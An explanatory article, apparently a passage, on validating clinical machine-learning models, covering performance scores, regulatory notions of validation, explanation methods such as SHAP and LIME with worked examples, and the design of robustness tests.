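# Explanation methods and robustness tests in the validation of clinical machine-learning models

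## What has to be shown before a clinical model can be called valid?

A clinical machine-learning model uses patterns in the records of earlier patients to estimate something about a patient, such as the probability of a disease or of death. Developers usually judge such a model by how well its estimates match what happened to patients outside its training data. A model can do well on this comparison and still use the wrong information, or fail on patients unlike those it was trained on. Two kinds of checks address these problems. Explanation methods (explainable AI, or XAI) estimate what a model's output depends on, and robustness tests change the inputs or the setting and record what the model does.

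### How developers score a model

In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) built several models that estimate the risk of death for patients in intensive care. They used 21,139 cases from MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital. Each case contains 17 kinds of measurement taken over 48 hours, including heart rate, blood pressure, glucose and temperature, and a label that records whether the patient died in hospital (13.2% did). The measurements are the model's inputs, called features. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its output close to the labels. The trained model takes a new patient's measurements and returns a number between 0 and 1, which counts as a warning if it is above some threshold (0.22 in one set of tests).

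A flexible enough model can match its training data almost perfectly and still be useless for other patients, so developers hold some cases back for testing. Pias and colleagues trained on 70% of the cases, used 15% to adjust the models and choose the warning threshold, and kept the last 15% as a test set. The test score can be trusted only if nothing from the test cases influenced the training. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, call such influence data leakage and count it among the most common pitfalls in clinical machine learning. It can go unnoticed, for instance when a developer fills in missing values with averages over all patients before splitting the data.

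A held-out test of this kind is internal validation, because the test patients come from the same population as the training patients. External validation uses patients from another place, period or setting where clinicians might use the model. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of ADNEX, which estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Its developers built it with data from 5,909 people recruited between 1999 and 2012, and a later study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019. Pias and colleagues instead trained a new model on eICU, another intensive-care dataset. This tests whether the method for building the model works elsewhere, but not whether the original model does.

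Clinical models are scored mainly on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the degree to which a model gives higher risks to patients who have the event than to those who do not. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). If every patient who has the event is paired with every patient who does not, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the patient with the event has the higher predicted risk. It is 0.5 for a model with no discriminating ability and 1 for a perfect one. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients given a risk of 20% have the event.

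Suppose a model gives risks of 0.8 and 0.3 to two patients who die, and 0.4 and 0.1 to two who survive. In three of the four possible pairs of a patient who dies and one who survives, the patient who dies has the higher risk, so the AUROC is 0.75. The risks add up to 1.6 expected deaths, against 2 actual deaths. Dividing every risk by 100 keeps the order and therefore the AUROC the same, but reduces the expected deaths to 0.016. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point with ADNEX, whose AUROC in the later study was 0.91. Dividing its risks by 100 would leave that AUROC unchanged, but following the model would then mean advising even women at extremely high risk of cancer against advanced surgery.

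### What a good score leaves open

Discrimination and calibration are averages over a test set, and the test set usually resembles the training set. When one hospital's records are split at random, both sets reflect the same monitors, admission policy and charting habits. A high score then shows that the model works for more patients like those it was trained on, but it is little evidence that the model will work for next year's patients or another hospital's.

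A model can also score well overall while failing on a rare condition. A test set of 15% of the MIMIC-III cases contains about 3,170 patients, of whom roughly 420 died. If a dangerous state affected one patient in 200 and killed half of them, the test set would contain about 16 such patients and eight such deaths. Those eight deaths would appear in fewer than 2% of the pairs used to calculate the AUROC, so a model could rank all eight below every survivor and lose less than 0.02. Calibration can hide the same failure. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of models for joint replacement, distinguishes mean calibration, where the average predicted risk matches the average event rate, from strong calibration, where the match holds for every combination of patient characteristics. A model can have mean calibration and still be badly wrong about patients with very low blood sugar.

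Pias and colleagues tried to fill this gap with artificial test cases that represent severe illness, and their death-risk models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries among them. Doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 artificial intensive-care cases, and the researchers labelled the rest using published ranges for healthy people. The result therefore measures how far the models depart from medical expectation rather than how many deaths they missed. It is still a failure, and the ordinary test set was poorly suited to reveal it.

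A model may also rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to the disease. A shortcut raises the model's score just as a real sign does. One possible shortcut in the intensive-care data is the number of times each vital sign was measured. Pias and colleagues included this count among the six statistics they used to summarise each vital sign, because some types of model cannot take hourly data directly. The count partly reflects how ill the patient was, since staff check sicker patients more often, but it also reflects the ward's routine and staffing. It would mean something different in a hospital where machines record every value automatically. The results don't show that any of these models relied on the count, but the AUROC would not reveal it if one did.

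External validation catches shortcuts that do not carry over to a new hospital, but it misses any that both hospitals share. It is also less common than one would hope. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* (2020) found that most earlier models of in-hospital death had never been externally validated, and that nobody had evaluated those models prospectively, on patients as they arrived. In brain imaging, Haj Qasem, Al Sariera and colleagues (2026) found in *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for Brain Tumor Analysis* that most studies rely on a single dataset or institution and that prospective evaluation is very rare.

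### What regulators mean by validation

Machine-learning researchers often call the data they use to adjust a model the "validation set". Medical-device regulators use "validation" much more broadly. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, warns about this confusion in its April 2026 draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*. The draft defines validation as objective evidence that a device can consistently meet the requirements of a specific intended use. It also separates external validation, which concerns the model, from clinical evaluation, which covers the whole device together with its users and their workflow.

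The standard account of clinical evaluation is older. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017) divides it into three parts.

Valid clinical association is the extent to which the software's output is clinically accepted or scientifically well founded and corresponds to the patient's real condition. A manufacturer can support it with existing literature and professional guidelines, or with new analyses and trials. Some associations are well established and others are novel. IMDRF's example of a novel one is software that combines mood or pollen count with gait and blood pressure to detect the start of a decline in health. The 2026 draft applies the same idea to features, and recommends that developers who select them choose ones with biological and scientific support. Under the draft, additional validation on a wide variety of datasets may compensate where the science is incomplete.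 That is reasonable for a relation that medicine has yet to explain, but less so if the model relies on a shortcut present in all the datasets.

Analytical validation asks whether the software processes its input correctly and produces accurate, reliable and precise output. This includes showing that the software meets its specifications, which is difficult for machine learning because the training procedure determines details that nobody specifies in advance, such as how much a predicted risk of death should rise as potassium falls. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) describes this missing specification as a main reason why established methods of safety assurance are hard to apply to such systems.

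Clinical validation tests whether using the software's output achieves the intended purpose in the target population and in the context of care. IMDRF wants a positive effect on health, but its list of suitable measures includes measures of prediction, such as sensitivity (the share of patients with the condition whom the software identifies), as well as measures of the outcomes of care, such as the number needed to treat. On a lenient reading, a manufacturer could meet the clinical validation requirement with accuracy figures alone.

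The 2017 document is not a regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had issued it as guidance but withdrew that guidance on January 7, 2026, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin in *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). IMDRF's 2026 draft still uses the 2017 definitions.

### Five questions about scientific soundness

A model is scientifically sound when its predictions rest on relations that are real, hold in the intended setting and support the intended use. IMDRF uses "scientific validity" more narrowly, as another name for valid clinical association. Scientific soundness involves five questions, and a model can do well on some and badly on others.

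1. What does the model rely on? Two death-risk models with the same AUROC may use quite different information, one of them mostly blood oxygen and the other mostly the number of measurements. The score does not distinguish them. A hospital choosing between them would want to know.

2. Does it respond in the right direction, and by enough, across each feature's range? Very low and very high body temperatures are both dangerous, so the risk should rise at both ends. The size of the rise matters too. For severe hypothermia, below 34 °C, one of the networks that Pias and colleagues tested raised its risk only to between 0.01 and 0.08. The direction was right, but the warning threshold was 0.22, so no alarm would have sounded.

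3. Does it hold under realistic variation? Sensors are noisy, values go missing, and the mix of patients changes. Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps performing as it should under a stated kind of variation, and the kind does need stating, since a model may tolerate noise and fail at a new hospital. A difference between the patients or measurements in the training data and those the model meets later is a distribution shift. IMDRF's 2026 draft gives one source of it: routine health records reflect decisions about cost and patients' preferences as well as illness, and so may not generalise to all settings.

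4. Is the relation it uses real, and is it causal where the use requires that? Zhang and colleagues discuss a model that predicts *E. coli* infection in intensive care, with an AUROC of 0.745. An explanation method named SHAP ranked sedative use among its most influential features. If staff only want to know which patients to watch, it hardly matters whether sedatives cause infection or merely mark the sicker patients, provided that the association is stable. If a doctor means to reduce sedation in order to prevent infection, it matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues warn that features with high SHAP values may reflect confounding or artefacts in the data, and that causal claims need separate methods.

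5. Does using it help patients? A prediction improves care only if somebody acts differently because of it, and the action has costs. Surgeons who use ADNEX with a threshold of 10% accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour that they treat correctly. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit, which sets the correct warnings against the false ones at an agreed rate of exchange. They hold that no AUROC value is high enough to make a model "useful" by itself. Even a favourable net benefit is a calculation from predictions and outcomes, though, and whether patients do better when clinicians have the model is something that only a study of its use can settle.

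Explanation methods mainly help show what a model relies on, by estimating how much its output depends on each feature. Robustness tests help answer the questions about response and variation, by deliberately changing features or settings and comparing the results with what should have happened. Both can also cast doubt on whether a relation is real, for instance by revealing a feature that should not influence the prediction but does. Jia and colleagues applied explanation methods to a model for weaning patients off mechanical ventilation and concluded that the methods have a valuable role in a safety case but are not enough on their own to assure safety.

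## How do explanation methods show what a model relies on?

Most explanation methods change a model's input, run the model again and summarize the differences in output as a number or a picture. They differ in what they change, so two bar charts that look alike can mean quite different things.

A global method describes the model's behaviour across a group of patients, and a local method explains a single prediction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the common methods by the question a clinician might have: permutation importance for which variables matter most overall, SHAP and LIME for why this patient received this prediction, and partial dependence for how the risk changes with one variable.

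A made-up model makes the methods easier to compare. It uses two features, blood oxygen and lactate, to predict a patient's risk of death. Lactate tends to build up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The predicted risk is 5% if both features are normal, 15% if only oxygen is low, 20% if only lactate is high, and 50% if oxygen is low and lactate is high. Low oxygen alone adds 10 percentage points, and high lactate alone adds 15. Together they add 45, so 20 points come from the combination, an effect statisticians call an interaction.

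### Permutation importance

To measure the permutation importance of oxygen, a developer scores the model on a set of patients, shuffles the oxygen column so that each patient has another patient's value, and scores the model again. If the AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.80, the importance of oxygen is 0.05. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (Di Martino and Delmastro, 2022) describes a similar method, ablation, which removes the feature instead of shuffling it.

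Another measure, for models built from decision trees, is impurity importance. Each split in a tree sorts patients into groups with more uniform labels, and a feature's impurity importance is the total gain in uniformity from the splits that use it. Padmanabhan and colleagues calculated it for a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on a public dataset of 1,189 heart-disease cases with 11 features. The slope of one segment of the exercise electrocardiogram and the type of chest pain ranked high in both the random forest and a logistic regression. This agreement suggests that the ranking does not depend on one type of model, but it does not show whether the ranking would hold for new patients. The researchers held back no patients for testing because they only wanted to demonstrate the methods.

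Neither measure shows the direction of a feature's effect, so a high importance for temperature doesn't show whether fever or low body temperature raises the predicted risk. Permutation importance is also an average, so it reflects rare conditions poorly, as the AUROC does. A feature that decides the prediction for one patient in 200 can have an importance close to zero.

### Partial dependence and individual response curves

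A response curve supplies the direction. The developer takes one patient, moves one feature through its range, leaves the others as they are and plots the output. The technical name is an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The average of these curves over all patients is the partial dependence plot:

$$PD_j(z)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(z,\,x_{i,-j})$$

Here *f* is the model, *z* is the value that every patient temporarily receives for feature *j*, and $x_{i,-j}$ denotes patient *i*'s own values for all other features.

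An average can hide differences between patients. In the two-feature model, a fall in oxygen raises the predicted risk from 5% to 15% for a patient with normal lactate, and from 20% to 50% for a patient with high lactate. If nine patients in ten have normal lactate, the partial dependence rises from 6.5% to 18.5%. No actual patient has this 12-point rise, whereas the individual curves show the actual rises of 10 and 30 points.

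Partial dependence combines every value of a feature with every patient's other data, including combinations that do not occur in real patients. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots largely avoid such combinations. They divide the feature's range into short intervals. For each interval, they take only the patients whose values fall within it, change the feature from one end of the interval to the other, and average the resulting changes in the model's prediction. They then add up these averages across the intervals.

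### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) uses a simpler model to imitate the original near a single patient's data. As Di Martino and Delmastro describe it, LIME creates random variations of the patient's data, records the original model's prediction for each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to variations closer to the patient's actual data. A penalty removes all but the most important features, and the coefficients of the remaining features are the explanation.

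The answer depends on what counts as near. Let *o* and *l* run from 0 (normal) to 1 (the patient's value), and let the model fill in the values between its four known risks:

$$\text{risk in \%} = 5 + 10\,o + 15\,l + 20\,o\,l$$

Close to a patient with both problems, the best linear fit has a slope of about 30 for oxygen and 35 for lactate. If the four original combinations are weighted equally, the slopes are 20 and 25. Both pairs correctly describe the same model, but over different neighbourhoods. If the model bends sharply even close to the patient, a linear fit may describe it badly whatever the width of the neighbourhood.

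### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) takes its rule from game theory. The Shapley value divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. In SHAP the players are the features, and the proceeds are the difference between this patient's prediction and a reference prediction. The features join one at a time. Before a feature joins, the calculation uses a reference value or an average over other patients, and afterwards it uses the patient's own value. A feature's SHAP value is the change in output when it joins, averaged over every possible order:

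$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{p!}\sum_{R}\left[v(S_i^R\cup\{i\})-v(S_i^R)\right]$$

There are *p* features and *p*! orders *R*. $S_i^R$ is the set of features that join before feature *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* have joined. Many papers write the same quantity as a sum over sets, with a weight for the number of orders that produce each set:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

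Two features can be ordered in only two ways, so the arithmetic fits in a small table. The reference patient has normal oxygen and lactate.

| Order of joining | Oxygen adds | Lactate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen, then lactate | 15 − 5 = 10 | 50 − 15 = 35 |
| Lactate, then oxygen | 50 − 20 = 30 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 20 | 25 |

The two SHAP values add up to the 45-point rise. Each feature receives what it adds alone plus half of the 20-point interaction.

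Correcting the oxygen in the model's input lowers the risk from 50% to 20%, a drop of 30 points, although oxygen's SHAP value is only 20. The SHAP value is the average of the 30 points that low oxygen adds when lactate is high and the 10 points it adds when lactate is normal. This patient has high lactate, so only the 30 applies. Correcting the lactate instead would lower the risk by 35 points, compared with its SHAP value of 25. The two drops add up to 65 points, more than the whole rise of 45, so a method whose values must add up to 45 could not report both.

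Many users value the fact that a patient's SHAP values sum to the difference between the model's prediction for that patient and its average prediction. Padmanabhan and colleagues show one heart-disease patient whose SHAP values total −0.19, with −0.15 from the type of chest pain and +0.14 from the electrocardiogram slope. A single risk score would not have shown these two strong influences, which nearly cancel. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets a short list of mathematical conditions, including this one about the sum. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) questions whether these conditions, which come from economics, suit the explanation of models. For ranking features, for instance, the total is irrelevant, because multiplying every SHAP value by the same positive constant changes the total but not the ranking.

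SHAP values also depend on the reference. If the reference is a patient who already has high lactate and normal oxygen, the low oxygen receives the full 30 points and the lactate receives none. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) examines a neural network that uses health-survey data to predict death. It explains the prediction for one older man twice, once against 1,000 randomly chosen people and once against 1,000 men over 60. His age can account for much of his difference from the general sample, but far less of his difference from other older men. A SHAP chart that omits its comparison group is therefore hard to interpret.

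The quantity divided among the features can also vary. *Multi-modal Learning based Prediction for Disease* (2023) applies the formula to a model of fatty liver disease and finds that body-mass index (BMI) contributes most. It defines *v*(*S*) as the model's predictive performance with the features in *S*, so its values measure how much BMI improves the model's performance, not how far BMI changed one patient's predicted risk.

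The number of sets of features doubles with each extra feature. Seventeen features give 131,072 sets, so software usually samples them or uses a shortcut suited to the type of model.

### Gradient methods

A neural network allows a quicker approach. Software can calculate its gradient, which is the set of slopes of the output with respect to each feature, in one backward pass through the network. For the patient with both problems in the two-feature model, the slopes are 30 for oxygen and 35 for lactate. These equal the effects of fully correcting each feature only because the model's output changes linearly with each feature when the other is fixed. The output of a real network curves, so the gradient is reliable only for very small changes. If a predicted risk has levelled off near 100%, the gradient can be close to zero for the features that raised it.

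Integrated gradients deals with levelling off by adding up slopes along a path from a baseline input *x′* to the patient's input *x*:

$$\phi_j=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, all features move together from baseline to patient. In the two-feature model, the slope for oxygen rises from 10 to 30 and the slope for lactate rises from 15 to 35, so the attributions are 20 for oxygen and 25 for lactate. These match the SHAP values here, but the two methods can disagree on more complicated models.

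Here too, the attributions depend on the baseline, which for images is often an entirely black picture. A pixel that is black in the patient's scan then has $x_j-x'_j=0$ and receives an attribution of zero, even if that dark area is the sign of disease.

Grad-CAM produces the coloured heatmaps common in papers on medical imaging. It applies to convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of filters. The last of these layers holds a set of coarse maps $A^k$, each recording where some learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the chosen diagnosis's score over all positions in a map to obtain that map's weight $\alpha_k$. It then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image:

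$$L=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The coarse maps may have only 7 by 7 cells for an image 224 pixels wide, so each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. A heatmap this coarse can mark the lower left lung but not the edge of a nodule. It also doesn't show which feature of the marked area influenced the score.

### Why an attribution does not predict a response

A gap like the one between 20 and 30 points for oxygen can appear even in a model with one feature, where there are no interactions. If temperature were the only feature, its SHAP value would be the patient's predicted risk minus the average predicted risk. Suppose the predicted risk rises at both ends of the temperature range. A very cold patient then has a positive SHAP value, even though raising the temperature would lower the predicted risk. A patient somewhere between cold and normal has a predicted risk equal to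 the average and therefore a SHAP value of zero, but a small change in temperature may still change that patient's predicted risk sharply.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generalise this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result covers methods that are complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. Linear means that if a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. For any attribution and any behaviour near the patient, such as a rise or a fall in risk as potassium increases, a flexible enough class of models, such as ordinary neural networks, contains a model with both. Someone who sees only the attribution is therefore not guaranteed to do better than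 a coin toss at telling whether the output would rise or fall.

The proof changes the model's outputs far from the patient, where the baseline data lie, until the method gives the required attribution. This is a worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for trained models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They moved features by up to 10% of their range in both directions and compared the networks' actual responses with what the attributions suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did clearly better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did so on the image datasets. None of the datasets contained patient records, and the problem does not arise for linear models, so the failure rate for a typical clinical model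 is unknown.

I would be unfair to blame SHAP for this, since its definition never promised a slope.

It is a mistake to treat a feature's attribution score as a prediction of how the model's output will change when that feature changes. A more direct test is to change the feature, run the model and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough such runs will show whether a model responds to a feature, provided its output cannot change arbitrarily fast. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity to ten features together more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

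The same misreading appears in research on clinical trial design. In *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI*, Liu, Rizzo and colleagues (2021) used the records of 61,094 people with advanced lung cancer to imitate completed trials under different eligibility criteria. They used Shapley values to measure how much each criterion contributed to the hazard ratio, which compares the death rates of two treatment groups. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, Liu's team took a Shapley value near zero as a sign that the criterion made no difference to the hazard ratio.

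Dropping a trial criterion can change the hazard ratio even if the criterion's Shapley value is zero. In an invented example, the ratio is 0.80 with no criteria, 0.75 with criterion A alone, 0.75 with criterion B alone, and 0.80 with both. Adding A first lowers the ratio by 0.05 and adding it second raises it by 0.05, so its Shapley value is zero. Yet dropping A from a trial that uses both criteria changes the ratio from 0.80 to 0.75. This example doesn't depend on the impossibility theorem, which may not strictly apply here because it assumes features with many possible values, while a criterion is either in force or not.

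Liu and colleagues' main result is better supported than their reading of near-zero values because it directly compares one set of eligibility criteria with another. They estimated that broadening the criteria more than doubled the pool of eligible patients on average and lowered the hazard ratio by an average of 0.05.

Makgoeng, Gamalo and colleagues (2026) still take a Shapley value near zero to suggest that a criterion has no significant effect on the treatment estimate. In *Data-driven trial design*, they applied a modified version of the method to trials of dupilumab, a drug for asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and kept only criteria with negative values. For COPD, this left nine of 29 criteria and raised the number of eligible patients from 4,333 to 118,739. They report that the treatment estimate changed by less than 10%, but their results give a ratio of flare-up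 rates of 0.51 under all 29 criteria and 0.35 under the nine. This difference may be chance, because the first figure is very uncertain (confidence interval 0.24 to 0.79). Still, the results do not establish that the discarded criteria made no difference.

### What correlated features do to SHAP

Clinical features are often correlated. People with a large waist usually have a high BMI, and patients with failing kidneys have several abnormal blood values. SHAP has to fill in values for the features it has not yet added, which it can do in two ways.

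The marginal version draws values for the features not yet included from other patients, ignoring the features already included. The conditional version draws them from patients who resemble this one on the included features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call these versions interventional and observational. They note that the original SHAP paper defined the conditional version but used the marginal one as an approximation, so the name "SHAP" alone does not show which version a study used.

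Suppose a model's output is the patient's waist measurement, on a scale where the average is 0. The patient scores 1 on both waist and BMI, which have a correlation of 0.8. Under the conditional version, if the BMI is known first, it raises the expected waist, and so the expected output, from 0 to 0.8, and the waist then adds 0.2. If the waist is known first, it adds 1 and the BMI adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.6 for waist and 0.4 for BMI, even though the model does not use BMI. Under the marginal version, the calculation does not use the BMI to estimate the waist, so BMI gets 0 and waist gets 1.

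Chen and colleagues found this effect in real data. They trained a linear model on 25,535 participants in a US health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They left BMI out of the model but included it among the features to explain. The marginal SHAP values for BMI were zero, but the conditional ones were not, and the conditional values for the other features shrank. Only conditional SHAP gave importance to the unused BMI, although accounts of this case sometimes say this of SHAP in general. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves that marginal Shapley values are always zero for a feature that the model ignores, while conditional ones need not be.

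If developers exclude ethnicity from a model, a non-zero conditional SHAP value for ethnicity can reveal that other features stand in for it. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they changed loan applicants' features in order of their SHAP values, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking than the conditional one. In another, they simulated a drug response from 40 out of 1,000 genes in leukaemia samples. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, because conditional values give credit to informative genes even when the model uses correlated genes instead.

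The marginal version is usually better for validation because the aim is to learn what this model does. However, it mixes values from different patients, which can create impossible combinations, such as a very large waist with a very low BMI. The explanation then depends partly on the model's predictions for these combinations. Permutation importance and partial dependence have the same problem.

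If two blood tests carry nearly the same information, one model may learn to use only the first and another may share the weight between them, with almost equal accuracy. No version of SHAP can reverse this effect of correlation on training. A low attribution therefore means that the model makes little use of a test, which may still be medically informative.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a patient's features that would change the model's output. To find it, software searches for the input *x′* closest to the patient's input *x* for which the model gives the desired result. According to Di Martino and Delmastro, the basic method came from work on neural networks, where gradients can guide the search. Later methods extend it to other models, or steer the search towards typical members of the desired class so that the altered patient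 record looks more realistic.

If the two-feature model sounds an alarm at a risk of 25%, the patient at 50% has at least two counterfactuals. Normal oxygen would lower the risk to 20%, and normal lactate would lower it to 15%. The software's choice between them depends on how it measures distance, for instance how many units of lactate count as much as one point of oxygen saturation. A feature missing from the returned counterfactual may therefore matter as much as the one that appears in it.

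Unlike a SHAP value, a counterfactual shows how the model actually responded when the software ran it on an altered input. But it describes only the model, so it cannot establish whether treating a patient's oxygen level would change the patient's real risk, which is a causal question.

An anchor is a set of conditions, such as "oxygen below 88% and lactate above 4", under which the model almost always makes the same prediction, whatever the values of the other features.

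### Models readable by construction

Some models need no separate explanation method because people can read the calculation itself. A logistic regression is a list of coefficients, and a small decision tree is a flow chart. The explainable boosting machine is a more flexible model of this kind. It predicts the log-odds of an event, the logarithm of the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, as a sum of curves:

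$$\log\frac{\text{risk}}{1-\text{risk}}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve for one feature, and each $f_{jk}$ is a surface for a selected pair of features. Training builds the curves from many small decision trees, visiting the features in turn and using each tree to slightly correct one feature's curve. A doctor can see from the potassium curve exactly how much the model adds to the log-odds at each value.

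The choice of scale affects what counts as an interaction. The oxygen and lactate model has a large interaction when risk is measured in percentage points. On the log-odds scale, adding the two separate effects would give a risk of about 46% for the patient with both problems, so an explainable boosting machine would need only a small pair term to reach 50%. SHAP values also change with the scale, so a chart should be labelled as showing either probabilities or log-odds.

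The curves describe the model exactly rather than approximately, but a curve that is easy to read can still show a medically wrong relationship. Correlated features also make the curves harder to interpret. For example, training can shift weight between the curves for waist and BMI with little effect on accuracy.

### The methods side by side

| Method | What stays fixed | What changes | What the result means | Common misreading |
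|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | The model and all other features | One feature, shuffled among patients | Loss of predictive performance | A low value means the feature matters for nobody |
| Partial dependence | Every patient's other features | One feature, set to the same value for all | Average output at that value | Every patient responds like the average |
| Individual response curve | One patient's other features | One feature, across its range | Model output for that patient at each value | The patient's real risk would follow the curve |
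| LIME | The model | Many features at once, near one patient | Slope of a local linear imitation | The slope holds far from the patient |
| SHAP, marginal | Features that have joined, at the patient's values | One feature joins, in every order | Share of the difference from the reference | Correcting the feature would change the output by this amount |
| SHAP, conditional | As above | As above, with related features moving along | Share that includes information about other features | A non-zero value means the model uses the feature |
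| Gradient | All other features | One feature, by a tiny amount | Slope at the patient's values | The slope predicts the effect of a large change |
| Integrated gradients | The baseline and the path | All features together, from baseline to patient | Share of the difference from the baseline | Zero means the output is insensitive to the feature |
| Grad-CAM | The image and the network | Nothing; it uses gradients at an inner layer | Coarse areas that support a diagnosis | The model saw the same sign there as a radiologist would |
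| Counterfactual explanation | As many features as possible | The fewest or smallest changes that alter the result | One way to obtain a different output | Features outside the answer do not matter |
| Explainable boosting machine | The model's other terms | One feature along its curve | Exact contribution in log-odds | A readable curve is a causal effect |

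## How is a model's robustness tested?

The result of a robustness test applies only to the kind of change the tester chose. *Show and tell* (Marconi and Cabitza, 2025) quotes an international standard that defines robustness as keeping the intended level of performance "under any circumstances", which no finite set of tests could establish.

### Eight concepts of robustness

*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) covers literature up to March 2023. It includes 274 records that describe a notion of robustness clearly enough to classify, and groups these notions into eight concepts.

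| Concept | Clinical example |
|---|---|
| Input perturbations and alterations | Blur, rotation or a change of brightness in a medical image |
| Missing data | A COVID-19 model that receives only some of its usual inputs |
| Label noise | Training labels that record a treatment decision instead of a diagnosis |
| Imbalanced data | A COVID-19 dataset in which 11% of patients died and 89% survived |
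| Feature extraction and selection | Texture measurements from breast ultrasound under different contrast settings |
| Model specification and learning | Different settings of the training procedure |
| External data and domain shift | Sepsis prediction for emergency admissions and for planned procedures |
| Adversarial attacks | Words swapped in a clinical note in order to change an automatic diagnosis |

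Testers can try altered inputs, missing data, data from new sites and attacks on a finished model. Testing the effects of label noise, imbalanced data or training settings usually requires retraining the model, because these affect the training itself.

Researchers study different robustness concepts depending on the data and the model. Balendran and colleagues counted 526 combinations of medical specialty, data type, model type and concept. Input perturbations made up 27% of them and imbalanced data only 3%. Missing data accounted for 20% of the combinations that used clinical data such as laboratory values. Adversarial attacks accounted for 22% of those that used images, and appeared only with deep learning (neural networks with many layers). Some of these differences make sense, because an attacker can alter an image so slightly that nobody notices, but it is harder to say what an unnoticeable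 change to a potassium value would be.

These shares show what researchers mean by robustness, not how often models fail. The search relied mainly on the words "robust", "noise" and "perturbation", so it may have missed papers that call the same thing "stability" or "reliability".

### How to build a test

To test whether a death-risk model tolerates errors in blood pressure readings, a hospital first has to decide which kind of error to test. Random error pushes some readings up and others down, whereas a badly calibrated monitor shifts every reading the same way. A uniform shift can make every predicted risk too low while leaving the AUROC almost unchanged.

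The tester then chooses a realistic size for the error. If repeated readings on the same patients have a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, then noise of 8 mmHg is realistic and noise of 40 mmHg is not. For a change of site, the tester can estimate the size from the records of two hospitals, for instance from the difference in their average lactate or in the share of patients with a lactate value.

The tester then applies the noise at increasing levels, such as 4, 8 and 16 mmHg, with many random draws at each level. The results show whether performance declines gradually or drops sharply, and how much noise beyond ordinary measurement error the model can tolerate.

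Before running any tests, the tester writes down what counts as failure. For example, the model might fail if, at 8 mmHg, its AUROC falls by more than 0.01 or more than 2% of patients cross the alarm threshold. The limit on crossings is needed because the AUROC can stay the same while individual patients gain or lose an alarm. Setting the limits in advance stops anyone from choosing them to fit the results.

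In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) treat an explicit statement of how a model should behave as a contract, and a "stress test" can show that the model violates it. Their stress tests take three forms. A stratified evaluation compares subgroups within an ordinary test set. A shifted evaluation uses a test set that differs from the training data in a known way, such as images from a new camera. A contrastive evaluation compares altered versions of the same case, as when a tester varies one or two features across their range or generates a "what if" version of an image.

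The robustness specification must also define when the output should change. A model that returned a risk of 13% for every patient would pass any test of tolerance to small input errors. Testers therefore also need a test in which the patient's condition really worsens and the predicted risk should rise.

### A test against real measurement error

Most noise tests use computer-generated noise, but Eisenhofer, Peitzsch and colleagues (2025) used repeated blood measurements in *Robustness of steroidomics-based machine learning for diagnosis of primary aldosteronism*. In primary aldosteronism, the adrenal glands release too much of the hormone aldosterone, which raises blood pressure. The model is a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between patients with and without the disease and turns the concentrations of seven steroids into a probability score. This line of work goes back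 to *Use of Steroid Profiling Combined With Machine Learning* (2020), in which aldosterone, 18-oxocortisol and 18-hydroxycortisol contributed most to separating the groups.

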